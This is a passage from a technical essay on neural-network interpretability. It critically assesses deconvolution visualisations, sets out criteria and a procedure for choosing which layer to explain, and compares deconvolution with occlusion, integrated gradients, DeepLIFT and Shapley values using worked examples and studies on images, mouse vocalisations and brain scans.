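They then went further and gave the decoder random weights as well, so that nothing in the whole system had learned anything. Contours were still visible in reconstructions of a cat photograph from the first three blocks, and very faintly from the fourth. The quality fell as the layers became smaller:

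| Part of VGG-16 | Numbers it holds |
|---|---|
| Input image | 154,587 |
| Block 1 | 3,297,856 |
| Block 2 | 1,663,488 |
| Block 3 | 831,744 |
| Block 4 | 430,592 |
| Block 5 | 115,200 |

To separate the effect of layer size from that of depth, He and colleagues connected the image directly to a deep block, skipping the blocks in between. The reconstructions were about as good as before, so they concluded that layer size matters a great deal and depth only a little. They based this conclusion on one image of a cat, judged by eye. They have better evidence that size matters from a shallow random network, where they varied the number of feature maps per layer from 4 to 2,048, using 30 networks for each setting and 50 photographs. Reconstructions improved as the number of maps increased.

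Layer size can't be the whole explanation, because a *trained* decoder reconstructed images well even from block 5 of the random network. The information had survived in this smallest block, but the random decoder couldn't recover it. A deconvolution can likewise be poor even when the layer retains the information.

A more recent study of sound shows how much a deep layer can keep. Park, Tsukamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Natural sounds can be reconstructed from human neuroimaging data using deep neural network representation*, wanted to reconstruct sounds from brain scans. They first checked whether their decoder could recover sounds from a sound-recognition network's true activations. They compared each recovered spectrogram (a picture of a sound's frequencies over time), pixel by pixel, with the spectrograms of the original and one of 49 other test sounds. For the last of the network's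 13 convolutional layers, which they call Conv5, the recovered sound was closer to the original in about 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The 95% is the share of comparisons in which a recovered sound resembled its original more than it resembled one alternative, not the share of each sound that the decoder recovered. On average, two or three of the 49 alternatives were still closer to the recovered sound than the original was. The layer also holds 53,760 numbers for each four-second sound, twice as many as the 26,880 pixels in the spectrogram. The final layer has only 309 numbers, and recovery from it was much worse in the pixel comparison. It still succeeded more than 90% of the time when Park and colleagues compared the sounds using high-level features from another network.

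### Does the decoder supply the missing detail?

A decoder trained on a million photographs learns that grass is usually green, so if it draws green grass, the colour may come from its training and not from the layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on older, hand-designed image features computed from greyscale versions of the photographs. Those features contained no colour, yet the decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. The decoders left some people grey and occasionally produced the wrong colour.

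One way to answer the objection is to test the decoder on unusual inputs, where it can't rely on familiar examples. Park and colleagues recovered artificial sounds with high fidelity, even though the decoder's training data included no sounds of that kind. They still acknowledge that the decoder's training data and design may bias its output.

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, offer a more systematic answer, called ClaDec. They train a decoder on one layer of a classifier, then train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture. The reference's lower layers and decoder are trained together, only to reproduce images. If both reconstructions are blurred in the same way, the decoder's design is probably responsible. They attribute only the differences to the classifier.

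The next table shows their results for a VGG network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. It lists the reconstruction error and the accuracy of new classifiers they trained on the reconstructed images.

| Layer, counting back from the output | Error, ClaDec | Error, reference | Accuracy, ClaDec | Accuracy, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 0.08 | 0.01 | 49% | 43% |
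| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.02 | 48% | 41% |
| Third | 0.13 | 0.05 | 43% | 37% |
| Second | 0.11 | 0.06 | 41% | 37% |
| Last | 0.16 | 0.12 | 31% | 37% |

The classifier's layers always gave worse reconstructions than the reference did, but those reconstructions were more useful than the reference's for telling classes apart at every layer except the last. The classifier seems to have lost mostly information irrelevant to telling classes apart.

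The last row shows why a reference is useful. The reference has an error of 0.12, so most of the 0.16 error comes from compressing an image into 100 numbers with this particular architecture rather than from training for classification. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the last layer had an error of 0.24 and the reference had an error of 0.04, so training for classification accounted for most of the error.

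In a separate experiment, Schneider and Vlachos also found that training made reconstructions worse, as He and colleagues had. The error, measured on a different scale, was 5.4 for an untrained classifier and 6.6 after four passes through the data. It fell to 6.1 after 64 passes, so longer training recovered some of what early training had lost, but the untrained network still gave the best reconstructions. The reference stayed at about 3.3 throughout.

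Schneider and Vlachos's control is limited because the reference's lower layers are trained to arrange information so that the decoder can use it easily, while the classifier's are not. A higher error for the classifier could therefore mean that the information is still there in a form this decoder can't use. Schneider and Vlachos point out that, in theory, a single number could encode a whole image without loss.

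The reference also can't show how much of a *good* reconstruction comes from general knowledge, since both decoders have learned what a handbag looks like. A simpler baseline would help here. A decoder that ignored the activations could do no better than output the average training image $\bar{x}$, so the share of the variation in the images that the activations let the decoder predict is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-f(\Phi(x))\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

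On new images, this measure is about 0 if the activations don't help and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The layer still gets credit for green grass when its activations only indicate grass. That is reasonable if we want to know what someone could infer from the layer, but it doesn't prove that the layer represents green.

### From a layer to a unit, and from a unit to a decision

If a decoder reconstructs parts of new images well, those parts can be inferred from the layer. A bad reconstruction is harder to interpret because the layer could lack the information or the decoder could be too weak. If a reference decoder does well on a layer of the same size, a weak decoder design is a less likely explanation. A bad deconvolution is even weaker evidence than a bad reconstruction that the layer lacks the information.

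Deconvolution fails to read information that is present in a whole deep layer, but a single deep unit contains little information about the photograph in the first place. Schneider and Vlachos also trained decoders on only some of the units in VGG's last convolutional layer. With 2% of the units, clothing that those units didn't respond to came out as faint overlays, such as sneakers mixed with trousers. With a single unit, one could only guess the class. Since a decoder trained for the job recovers so little from one activation, the fine detail in a deconvolution of one deep unit must come from the filters and switches on the way down, not from the activation.

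Reconstructing the input also doesn't explain a network's decision. The random VGG-16 gave better reconstructions than the trained one, although its classifications would be worthless. A network can carry a detail to its last layer without that detail affecting the predicted class.

Dosovitskiy and Brox demonstrated the difference with a photograph of a red apple, which they recoloured green and blue. Their decoder recovered the colour from the class scores each time, so the scores contained information about it. The evidence that colour affected the decision came from the predictions. AlexNet classified the red apple as a pomegranate, the green one as a Granny Smith and the blue one as a croquet ball, each with more than 90% confidence.

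## Which layer should be explained?

Activations in the layers near the output determine a network's decision almost directly, so those layers are the natural ones to examine when we want to explain the decision. However, deconvolution pictures of those layers tend to depend least on the unit they start from. In an early layer, a picture of an edge detector can be accurate and still reveal very little about why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

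The best layer to explain is therefore probably an intermediate one, but which one varies from network to network. Finding it requires measuring both representativeness and reconstruction validity at every layer. Researchers have mostly chosen layers for practical reasons instead, such as the size of the image patches they wanted to look at.

### How closely a layer reflects the decision

A standard way to find out what a layer contains is to train a simple classifier on its activations, usually one that only computes a weighted sum. The classifier is kept simple because a more powerful one could learn the computation that the later layers perform, and would then be accurate even on the earliest layers.

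For representativeness, the simple classifier should learn to predict the network's answer, not the correct label, because an explanation has to cover the network's mistakes too. Let $a_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for image $x$, $g_l$ the simple classifier trained on them, and $\hat y(x)$ the network's answer. The measure is then the share of $N$ new images on which the two agree:

$$R_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\,[\,g_l(a_l(x))=\hat y(x)\,].$$

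In most classifiers, $R_l$ can reach 100% at the last hidden layer, because the network's own output weights are a simple classifier of this kind. Choosing a layer by representativeness alone would therefore lead to the last hidden layer.

Layer size can distort the comparison. A convolutional layer may hold 160,000 numbers per image, while a fully connected one may hold only 120. With 160,000 inputs, a weighted sum can fit almost any set of labels on 10,000 training images, so only its results on new images are informative. Reducing every layer to the same number of inputs first also helps, for example by averaging each feature map.

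High agreement shows that the layer's activations predict the decision, but the network may not use them the way the simple classifier does. A more direct test is to set to zero the 5% of active units that the simple classifier relies on most, then compare the effect on the output with that of zeroing equally many active units chosen at random. The random units must be active because, in a layer where 93% of units are silent, a random 5% of *all* units would be mostly zeros already. Removing them would do almost nothing, so any other selection would look important by comparison. Removing the whole layer is uninformative because it breaks any network without shortcut connections.

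Class separation is a cheaper measure that needs no training. It is the average correlation between the activation patterns of images that received the same answer, minus the average for images that received different answers:

$$\Delta_l=\bar r_{\text{same}}-\bar r_{\text{different}}.$$

The subtraction removes any similarity that all images share. But the comparison includes every unit, so thousands of irrelevant units can obscure ten decisive ones.

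### Whether a picture belongs to its unit

The grey-square score $s$ from the discussion of unit swaps is one way to measure how valid a reconstruction is. It is high only if a unit's picture predicts that unit's behaviour better than another unit's picture does.

Another test is whether the highlighted part of the input can activate the unit by itself. Take two units $u$ and $v$ at the same position in a layer, so that the same patch of the image can affect both. Keep the fifth of the patch that the picture of $v$ marks most strongly, blur everything else, and run the network forward again. The reactivation of $u$ is

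$$A_{uv}=\frac{\text{activation of }u\text{ with only }v\text{'s region kept}}{\text{activation of }u\text{ for the whole image}}.$$

A high $A_{uu}$ alone proves little. The next table uses invented values for two layers.

| | Unit's own region | Another unit's region | Random region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Layer B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

The highlighted region restores 80% of the activation in both layers, but in layer B another unit's region does almost as well. The pictures for layer B probably mark the main object, which activates both units, and they contain hardly any information about either unit. The useful measure is the gap between the first two columns, which is 0.50 for layer A and 0.02 for layer B.

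The test only works for active units, because an inactive unit would make the denominator zero. The border of the kept region can also create edges that weren't in the photograph, so the random region serves as a control. Values can exceed 1 if the blurred part of the image had been suppressing the unit's activation.

Like the grey-square test, reactivation checks only the location a picture highlights, not the detail drawn there. Feeding the picture itself into the network could test the detail, but a weak response would be hard to interpret because the picture has arbitrary contrast and looks unlike anything in the training data.

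### Sorting mice by their calls

In *Classifying sex and strain from mouse ultrasonic vocalizations using deep learning*, Ivanenko, Watkins and colleagues (2020) measured something close to both quantities in the same network. They used 10,055 ultrasonic calls from 17 mice. Each mouse shared its cage with an anaesthetised female, so only that mouse could have made the sounds. They converted each call into a 100-by-100-pixel spectrogram and trained a network with six convolutional and three fully connected layers to tell male calls from female ones.

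The network classified 76.7% of calls correctly when tested on mice left out of its training. A regularised linear regression on the spectrograms classified 50.7% correctly, about what guessing would give. That regression is in effect the simple classifier described above, applied to the input. The network's output is also a weighted sum, applied to the last hidden layer. Somewhere between the input and the last hidden layer, the sex of the mouse must become much easier to extract, but Ivanenko and colleagues give no accuracy for the layers in between.

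They looked at class separation instead. Closer to the output, calls from the same sex produced more similar activation patterns, and calls from opposite sexes produced negatively correlated ones. This was clearest in the last fully connected layer, although the average correlation within a sex was still only about 0.2 there. Activations were also sparser in the fully connected layers than in the convolutional ones. These results suggest that representativeness increases with depth, but the comparison groups calls by the animal's true sex rather than by the network's prediction, which was wrong for nearly a quarter of them.

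Ivanenko and colleagues then made deconvolution pictures for every call and correlated each picture with the original spectrogram. The correlation rose quickly over the first layers and levelled off around the fourth or fifth convolutional layer, at 0.40 for male calls and about 0.46 for female ones. They also found that pictures from different units in the same layer became more alike with depth, until they were nearly identical at the highest level.

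### More faithful, or less selective?

Ivanenko and colleagues interpret both trends favorably. They take them to mean that the network represents the call more accurately with each layer and that its units represent it in increasingly similar ways.

This reading has a problem if it refers to whole layers. Each layer receives only the activations of the layer below, so it can't contain more information about the call than that layer does. Trained decoders therefore tend to recover images less well from deeper layers. If a picture gets closer to the original with depth, its resemblance to the original can't be a measure of how much information the layer holds.

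However, the reading could be right for a single feature map. A first-layer map might respond only to rising tones, so its picture would show only those parts of the call. A deeper map combines signals from all 256 maps below it and could respond to the call as a whole. If most deep maps responded to the whole call, their pictures would resemble both the call and one another.

The rival explanation is that the pictures lose neuron selectivity as the signal passes back down through the layers. A picture that starts in the first layer consists of copies of a single filter. One that starts in the second layer spreads its signal over up to 256 first-layer maps and so mixes many filters. With each further layer, the mixture depends less on where the signal started. This explanation also predicts that pictures from deeper layers will resemble the call more closely and look almost identical to one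 another, even if the units respond to quite different things. Nie and colleagues found the same combination in image classifiers, where deconvolution partly recovered the input whatever class they chose.

Both measures that Ivanenko and colleagues applied to the pictures would give a perfect score to a program that ignored the network and copied the spectrogram. The measures therefore can't distinguish between the readings.

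The published numbers do allow one further check. Suppose two pictures each have a correlation of $r$ with the original call, and let $c$ be the correlation between the parts of the two pictures that the original doesn't account for. Then

$$\mathrm{corr}(P_u,P_v)=r^2+(1-r^2)\,c.$$

If the pictures had only the call in common, $c$ would be zero and their correlation would be $r^2$, which is 0.16 for male calls and 0.21 for female ones. "Nearly identical" pictures must have a much higher correlation, and for a correlation of 0.9, $c$ would have to be almost 0.9 as well. The pictures therefore share a great deal that isn't in the original spectrogram, at least pixel for pixel, and increasing accuracy can't explain their similarity.

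The shared part could still be related to the call. Ivanenko and colleagues mention contamination around the call, and a blurred copy of a thin line correlates fairly weakly with the line itself. But blur that looks the same for every unit more likely comes from the filters they share on the way down to the input than from the units themselves.

### What the backward pass knew about the call

In most deconvolutions, pooling switches carry much of the information about the image. This network's table of layers lists no pooling, so it had no switches. The first two convolutional layers shrink the spectrogram by moving their filters two positions at a time. As Springenberg and colleagues point out, using larger steps is equivalent to pooling that always takes the top-left response. That position is the same for every input, so a switch would record nothing specific to the call.

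The results are puzzling because Springenberg and colleagues found that deconvolution without switches fails in higher layers. At least three things could explain why it seemed to work on mouse calls.

Each picture apparently started from a whole feature map, not a single activation. The filter sizes imply that one position in the fifth convolutional layer depends on at most 42 by 42 pixels, less than a fifth of the spectrogram, so a picture of a whole call needs many positions. If the network pads its inputs, every map from the second layer up has 25 by 25 positions, each corresponding to a block of 4 by 4 pixels. The active positions then already form a coarse outline of the call before the backward pass begins.

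The software may have added more detail. Ivanenko and colleagues used InFoCusp's *tf_cnnvis*, a visualisation library for TensorFlow networks. Its documentation cites Zeiler and Fergus but doesn't specify the backward rule at a ReLU. If the library also applies the ReLU masks, which record whether each unit was active, the method is guided backpropagation, which works well without switches. The masks could supply a lot of detail. Under the same assumption about padding, a signal from the fifth layer passes through about 1.1 million masked units on its way down to a spectrogram of only 10,000 pixels.

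The images of mouse calls also make the task easier because they are mostly thin bright lines on an empty background. Ivanenko and colleagues had also set the faintest 70% of values in each recording to zero. Even a rough outline would correlate fairly well with such an image, but not with a photograph, where every region contains something.

InFoCusp describes the technique's aim as reconstructing the input image from the information in a given layer. That is the aim of inversion, and by that standard a picture close to the original looks like a success. But if the picture is supposed to explain one unit, a close match with the whole input is more of a warning sign, unless the unit responds to the whole input.

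### A test that would decide

If Ivanenko and colleagues are right, the deep units have similar pictures because they respond to the same parts of the call. On the rival reading, the units respond to different parts, but deconvolution produces similar pictures anyway. To tell which reading is right, we need to measure what each unit responds to without using deconvolution.

The grey-square test, run on each feature map's total activity, shows which regions of the spectrogram that feature map depends on. If those regions are nearly identical across a layer's feature maps, the original reading is correct. If the regions differ but the deconvolution pictures don't, the pictures have lost their selectivity.

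The test would take little compute, because a single forward run gives the activity of every unit in every layer. A square of 10 by 10 pixels moved in steps of five has 361 positions, so 100 calls would need about 36,000 runs, which is fewer than four passes through the original data set.

An untrained copy of the network would be a useful control. If its pictures also level off at a correlation between 0.40 and 0.46, the resemblance comes from the architecture and the backward rule, not from what the network learned. If the software uses masks, another useful test would be to start the backward pass from one call's feature map but use another call's masks. If the picture resembled the call that supplied the masks, it would have little to do with the chosen unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the choice of unit had little effect on the picture when they swapped units in image classifiers.

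Until someone runs these tests, the rival reading seems more likely to me than the original, though the arithmetic above is only part of the reason.

The stronger reason is that deconvolution has repeatedly lost its selectivity in image classifiers, and nothing about a network for mouse calls should prevent the same loss.

### How other researchers chose their layers

In *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) applied deconvolution to a VGG-16 network they had trained to recognise whether a photograph contains a person. They examined only layers 3 to 9 of its 13 convolutional layers. The patches from layers 1 and 2 were too small to train a classifier on, and those from layer 10 upward covered most of the image, so each contained too much of the person to be informative.

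Part of the second problem comes from explaining whole feature maps. A single position in layer 10 depends on 92 by 92 pixels, about 17% of a standard 224 by 224 image, so the explanation of a map that is active in several places can easily cover most of the image. Explaining a single position instead might have made some of the later layers usable, at least in terms of patch size.

The cut-off also happens to avoid the sparsest layers. In the VGG-16 that Hu and colleagues measured, every convolutional layer from 10 onward had more zeros than any of layers 3 to 9. But Lengerich and colleagues don't mention sparsity as a reason for the cut-off, and they didn't test whether the pictures depended on the chosen unit.

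They measured how closely individual units follow the decision. They made 50 slightly noisy copies of each photograph and correlated every unit's activation with the network's output across the copies. They also ranked units from least to most variable, on the theory that a stable unit has detected something general. A unit that is inactive for all 50 copies doesn't vary and would rank first, so they had to discard weakly active units beforehand.

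For each ranking, they deconvolved the top five units per layer and checked by hand how many of the resulting patches contained part of a person. The stable units scored 96% and the units correlated with the output 93%. But a ranking based only on the sum of a unit's weights, which doesn't use the photograph, scored 94%. With only five test images, these differences amount to a few patches. Evidently a patch can land on the person even when the unit isn't well chosen, so the results can't show that layers 3 to 9 give valid explanations.

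Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2018), in *Constraint-Free Natural Image Reconstruction From fMRI Signals Based on Convolutional Neural Network*, come closer to stating the trade-off, though for inversion rather than deconvolution. To reconstruct photographs from the brain scans of people looking at them, they predicted the activations of a copy of AlexNet from the scans, then searched for an image that would produce those activations.

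For one of the two participants, the predicted and true activations had an average correlation of 0.283 in the third convolutional layer and 0.266 after the first pooling layer. Zhang and colleagues tried the third convolutional layer, where prediction was better, but the images came out badly, so they used the first pooling layer instead. They explain that inverting a higher layer distorts the image more, even when the activations come directly from the original photograph. When people matched a photograph with one of two reconstructions from the pooling layer, they chose correctly 80.1% of the time for one participant and 70.4% for the other, compared with 50% by chance.

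The drawback was that the images contained almost only low-level information, such as edges, textures and positions. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several layers to recover the meaning of the image as well. This makes sense for inversion, because one image can match the activations of several layers at once. It is less obviously useful for deconvolution. If one picture depends on the unit it is meant to explain and another doesn't, adding them together only makes the first harder to read.

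*Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (Liu, Zeng and Gifford, 2019) gives two competing requirements for choosing a layer. Its method, DeepResolve, works on networks that predict properties of DNA, such as where a protein will bind. It searches for the activations in one chosen layer that maximise a class score. The units of that layer should respond to patterns about as long as a motif, a short DNA sequence that a protein recognises, which rules out layers that are too early or too late. The layer should also be close to the output, because every non-linear layer in between makes the results less stable.

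For many such networks, Liu and colleagues recommend the layer between the convolutional and fully connected parts, which is close to where Grad-CAM usually operates in image classifiers. But for DeepSEA, a network with three convolutional layers, they found the input to the last convolutional layer more informative. Classes also looked more alike at layers nearer the input, since many classes share the same simple features. The right layer depends partly on how fine a distinction the researcher wants to draw.

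Biologists already know many of the motifs, so DeepResolve's results can be checked against them, an advantage image researchers rarely have. In tests on 422 networks, one of the method's five top-ranked filters matched the known motif in 421 cases. This is strong evidence for the ranking of filters, but those networks had only one convolutional layer, so the tests can't support any particular choice of layer.

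### A procedure for choosing

Both quantities should be measured at every layer before anyone looks at the pictures, because a sharp picture makes its layer seem like the right choice. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure how well a simple classifier on each layer predicts the network's answer, and confirm the result by removing units.
2. Measure the grey-square score $s$ and the reactivation gap for a sample of active units in each layer.
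3. Discard every layer that fails either validity test.
4. Choose the most representative of the remaining layers, and report the results for its neighbours too.

With invented numbers and a pass mark of 0.20 for both validity tests, the result might look like this:

| Layer | Agreement with the network | Grey-square score | Reactivation gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 0.40 | 0.42 | Passes |
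| 3 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.38 | Passes |
| 4 | 79% | 0.25 | 0.27 | Chosen |
| 5 | 88% | 0.22 | 0.06 | Fails |
| 6 | 95% | 0.03 | 0.01 | Fails |

Combining the scores into a single total would be a mistake, because a layer's importance to the decision can't make up for a picture that doesn't show what the layer responds to. For example, if agreement counted four times as much as each of the other two scores, layer 6 would get the highest total, although its pictures contain almost no information about its units.

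The pass mark is partly a matter of judgement. Shuffling the pictures among the units of a layer shows what scores chance would produce, but beating chance isn't enough, because with thousands of images even a tiny gap will be statistically significant. The first layer is a more useful reference point, because a unit's picture there is simply its filter, which anyone can check. One could require, say, half of the first layer's score, as long as the rule is fixed in advance.

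To compare layers fairly, the grey square and the kept region should grow with the image patch that can affect the unit. A square of 10 by 10 pixels covers the whole patch for a first-layer unit but almost none of it for a unit near the top. The comparison should also specify whether the activations come from before or after the ReLU and the pooling. Finally, the layer should be chosen on one set of images and scored on another, because its scores would otherwise look better than they are.

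Comparing pictures from neighbouring layers shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of layer. If the pictures from layers 3 and 4 both suggest that the network identified a car by its wheels, the finding is less likely to be an artefact of layer 4. Agreement with layer 5 would be much weaker evidence, because its pictures might show the wheels regardless of which unit was being explained. Any other attribution method used as a check should explain the same layer, because otherwise a disagreement could reflect the difference in depth.

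After choosing a layer, one must still choose which unit to explain. The usual choice is the unit with the strongest activation, but that unit may have little to do with the network's decision, as Zeiler and Fergus's car photograph showed. A better method is to remove candidate units one at a time and see how the output changes.

Sometimes no layer passes, which means deconvolution is the wrong method for that network. If only the earliest layers pass, their pictures can still show what individual units detect, but with agreement as low as 61%, they shouldn't be used to explain the network's decision.

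## Which other attribution methods can serve as checks?

A method is a useful check on deconvolution if it explains the same activation without passing signal through silent units or discarding negative signal, the steps that make deconvolution unreliable. Occlusion and Shapley values are the most independent checks because they only change the input and run the network forward. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are nearly as good and require less computation. Whether layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a good check depends on which of its rules one uses. Grad-CAM is too coarse to check detail, and guided backpropagation is too similar to deconvolution.

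The four-unit network used earlier to compare backward rules is small enough to test these methods by hand. Its output is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,0)-\max(x_2,0)+\max(x_2-x_1,0)+\max(-x_1,0).$$

For the input (2, 1), the output is 1, and deconvolution gives the two inputs scores of (−1, 1).

### Removing part of the input

Occlusion is the grey-square test in general form. It replaces a patch $p$ of the input with a neutral value and measures how far the output falls:

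$$\phi_p = f(x)-f(x_{\setminus p}).$$

In the four-unit network, setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, which gives that input a score of 1. Setting the second to zero raises the output from 1 to 2, which gives it a score of −1. The signs of both scores again disagree with the deconvolution.

The occlusion score for the first input includes an effect that the gradient at (2, 1) doesn't reflect, because a gradient describes only changes too small to switch a unit on or off. With both inputs present, hidden unit 3 receives −2 + 1 = −1 and is inactive. Without the first input, it receives 1, switches on and adds 1 to the output, so the output falls by 1 instead of 2. Occlusion needs no special rule for inactive units because the network recomputes every activation after each change.

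Occlusion requires one forward run per patch. A square of 32 pixels moved in steps of 8 across a 224 by 224 image needs 625 runs. Zang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CNN-LRP*, a study of radar images, complain about this amount of computation and add that different kinds of data may need differently designed occlusions. They also observe that researchers usually use such methods to verify other methods, as here, and seldom to produce the explanation itself.

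Occlusion fails when two parts of the input can stand in for each other. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network that computes

$$y = 1-\max(1-x_1-x_2,\,0).$$

If both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and removing either input leaves it at 1. Both occlusion scores are therefore zero, although removing both inputs would lower the output to 0. In a photograph, covering one wheel of a car may leave the output unchanged while the other wheel is visible. A larger occluding square helps only if it covers both wheels.

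As in the reactivation test, the edges of the patch can affect the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one remedy, which is to fill the patch with content that plausibly fits its surroundings, but this requires a second model to generate the content. Repeating the test with a grey patch and a blurred one needs no second model, and shows whether the result depends on what fills the patch.

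### Comparing with a baseline

The network that Shrikumar and colleagues use also shows that a silent unit can matter. At (0, 0), its only hidden unit has an activation of 1 and the output is 0. At (1, 1), the output is high because that unit is silent.

No backward method discussed so far credits the inputs for silencing the unit. The gradient and guided backpropagation both block the signal at the silent unit. Deconvolution would let a positive signal through, but the signal here is −1, so the backward ReLU removes it. To assign this credit, a method has to compare the input with another one for which the unit was active.

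Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, do this with *integrated gradients*. They choose a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the actual input $x$. At each step they compute the ordinary gradient. The score of input $i$ is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by its total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

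In the network of Shrikumar and colleagues, the hidden unit is active for the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient is (1, 1) in that half and zero in the rest, so each input gets a score of 0.5.

In the four-unit network, units 1 and 2 are active all the way from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 1), while units 3 and 4 are never active. The gradient is therefore (1, −1) throughout, and integrated gradients give (2, −1). These scores add up to 1, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness* and prove it for practically all networks in use.

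Deconvolution scores are closer to gradients than to contributions, so comparing them with integrated gradients requires multiplying them by the change in the input. This gives (−2, 1), the exact opposite of the integrated gradients. Real images also require this step because most programs first subtract the average colour, which makes many pixel values negative. At those pixels, a correct gradient and a correct contribution have opposite signs.

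Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference in output, so if they don't, the path needs more steps.

Choosing the baseline is harder. If we use (0, 2) instead of (0, 0) for the four-unit network, the output at the baseline is still 0, but integrated gradients now give (2/3, 1/3), so the second score becomes positive. The positive score is correct, because the second input fell from 2 to 1 and lowering it raises the output. We therefore can't interpret a score's sign without knowing the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero, even if it belongs to a black cat that the network recognised. Trying several baselines, or averaging over many training images as *expected gradients* do, reduces this problem.

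Completeness and a few similar principles also don't justify integrated gradients as strongly as Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the claims that these principles uniquely determine the method. They prove four replacement results, each showing that a different set of principles singles out integrated gradients, but these results don't help with choosing a baseline.

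Integrated gradients also aren't fully independent of deconvolution. Their gradients pass through the ReLU masks and pooling switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that these could dominate a gradient picture regardless of which unit it came from. The method recomputes the masks and switches at every step, but in the last few steps they are nearly the same as the photograph's.

Sundararajan and colleagues are right that deconvolution can give a score of zero to an input that changed the output, but they misdescribe the method. They write that it passes signal through a ReLU only if the unit is active, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of deconvolution. The backward ReLU is enough to cause the zero score, as the example from Shrikumar and colleagues shows.

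### Dividing credit between inputs that interact

DeepLIFT gets most of the benefit of integrated gradients from one backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues run the network on the input and on a reference input, then record how much each unit's activation $a$ and its incoming sum $z$ differ between the two runs. Under their *Rescale* rule, the backward pass multiplies the signal at each unit by

$$m=\frac{\Delta a}{\Delta z}$$

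where the gradient would use 0 or 1. In the layers between, it multiplies by the weights as usual. The final score is the multiplier that reaches an input times the change in that input.

If a unit is inactive for both the reference and the input, $\Delta a$ is zero and the signal stops. If it is active for the reference but inactive for the input, some signal passes. In the network $y=1-\max(1-x_1-x_2,0)$, the hidden unit's sum falls from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0, so $m$ is 1/2 and each input scores 0.5. For the four-unit network, DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives (2, −1), the same as integrated gradients.

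Neither result reflects the fact that unit 3 would switch on if only the second input were present. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, do. They start from the baseline, add the inputs one at a time and record how much each addition changes the output. They then average over all possible orders:

| Order | First input adds | Second input adds |
|---|---|---|
| First input, then second | 2 | −1 |
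| Second input, then first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For $d$ inputs, the average over orders is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. Occlusion covers only the case in which an input comes last, which is why it gave (1, −1).

Shrikumar and colleagues also offer a rule called *RevealCancel*, which separates the positive and negative influences on each unit. For silent unit 3, the second input pushes the sum up by 1 and the first pushes it down by 2. The second input would raise the activation from 0 to 1 if it acted alone and would change nothing if it acted after the first, so its contribution is the average, 0.5. By the same reasoning, the first input's contribution is −0.5. Adding these to the contributions through units 1 and 2 gives (1.5, −0.5), which equals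 the Shapley values.

The results (2, −1) and (1.5, −0.5) both satisfy completeness, and it is hard to call either wrong. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, which limits the result, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. It therefore makes sense to check a deconvolution against the signs and approximate ranking of the attributions, not their exact sizes.

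Exact Shapley values take too much computation for images. Even with the pixels grouped into 20 regions, there are about a million combinations to run. Estimating them by sampling 200 random orders of 50 regions takes about 10,000 runs. KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of combinations. DeepSHAP is much faster because, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, it approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT scores over many baselines. However, it uses DeepLIFT's backward pass, so it is less independent of deconvolution than sampling is.

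All versions must also define what it means for an input to be absent. One option is to replace it with a baseline value, which can create images unlike any in the training data. Another is to replace it with values that usually accompany the remaining inputs, which can give credit to a pixel the network doesn't use, simply because its neighbours depend on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two definitions agree only if the inputs are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

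DeepLIFT has a weakness of its own: its scores can depend on how a network is built, not just on what it computes. Take these two networks:

$$\max\big(\max(x_1,0)-1-\max(x_2,0),\,0\big), \qquad \max\big(\max(x_1-1,0)-\max(x_2,0),\,0\big).$$

The two networks have the same output for every input. At (3, 1) that output is 1, but with a zero reference DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the network on the left and (2, −1) for the one on the right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the Rescale rule as giving identical scores to equivalent networks. This example instead supports Sundararajan and colleagues, who say that DeepLIFT does not.

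### Why guided backpropagation is a weak check

Guided backpropagation is the obvious method to compare with deconvolution, since most libraries include it and its pictures are equally sharp. But the two methods share the backward ReLU, so they can make the same mistake together. Consider a network with two hidden units:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1+x_2,0)-\max(x_2,0).$$

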